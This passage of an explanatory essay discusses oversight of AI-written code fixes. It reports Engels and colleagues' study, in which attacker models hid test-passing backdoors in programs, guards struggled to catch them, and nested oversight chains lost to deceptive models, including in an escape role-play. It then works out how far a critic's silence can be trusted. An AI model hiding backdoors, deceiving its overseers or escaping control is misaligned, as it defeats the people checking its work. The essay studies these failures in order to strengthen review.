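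Engels and colleagues measured how steeply each side's ratings rose with general ability in four games. In debates about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters weren't much better at misleading them. The pattern reversed in the game closest to security review, in which an attacker model hid a backdoor in a short program and a guard model inspected the code. The altered program had to pass its tests but produce a wrong output on an input the attacker chose. The attackers' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the guards' barely rose.

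The stronger attackers did better because more of their backdoors worked. Among the backdoors that worked, the guards were no more likely to miss those from stronger models. However, the backdoors were often obvious to people and sat in single short programs, so this result may not hold for a malicious fix spread over several files.

The paper's best-known numbers concern a chain of guards. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then helps check a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each work 80 per cent of the time give 64 per cent overall. For an opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability, and with the best number of steps, the estimated chances of success were:

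- 51.7 per cent for debate
- 13.5 per cent for Mafia, a party game in which one player hides a secret role
- 10.0 per cent for hidden backdoors
- 9.4 per cent for a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its developer

Debate's 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other three figures but barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses wins half of all debates. All four numbers were calculated from fitted lines, and nobody built such a chain. The opponents were also models told to deceive, whereas most wrong fixes are honest mistakes.

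The slopes are therefore more useful than the percentages, which don't forecast how many bad fixes a maintainer will accept. A maintainer's skill changes slowly while models improve every few months, so an unaided maintainer is like a guard with a flat line. Giving the maintainer a critic that improves along with the models would make the line slope upwards. Running exploits changes the game being played, because a working exploit shows that a fix is bad no matter how capable the model that wrote the fix is.

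### When the critic finds nothing

A working exploit settles an objection, but a critic that finds no exploit leaves the reviewer with a probability. Let *e* be the share of fixes that are wrong and *k* the share of those for which the critic finds an input that proves it. If the project runs every objection and discards the false ones, the chance that a fix is wrong after the critic has found nothing is

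*e*(1 − *k*) ÷ (1 − *ek*)

If 20 per cent of fixes are wrong and the critic exposes half of those, 11 per cent of the remaining fixes are wrong. If it exposes 90 per cent of the wrong fixes, that falls to 2.4 per cent. The critic finding no fault in a fix can therefore be good evidence that the fix is correct, but only if the project knows how often the critic misses errors.

Critics may well miss faults more often than they invent them. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, critics mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers, and they seldom made up faults in right ones. Running the code catches invented faults very well but doesn't help with faults that nobody raised.

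A critic's track record can also go out of date when a project changes the model that writes its fixes. Suppose 20 per cent of the old model's fixes were wrong and the critic exposed 90 per cent of those, so that 2.4 per cent of the fixes that passed the critic were wrong. A new model then cuts the share of wrong fixes to 10 per cent, but its errors are subtler and the same critic exposes only 20 per cent of them. Now 8.2 per cent of the fixes that pass are wrong, more than three times the old rate, even though the new model writes better fixes and the critic objects less often.
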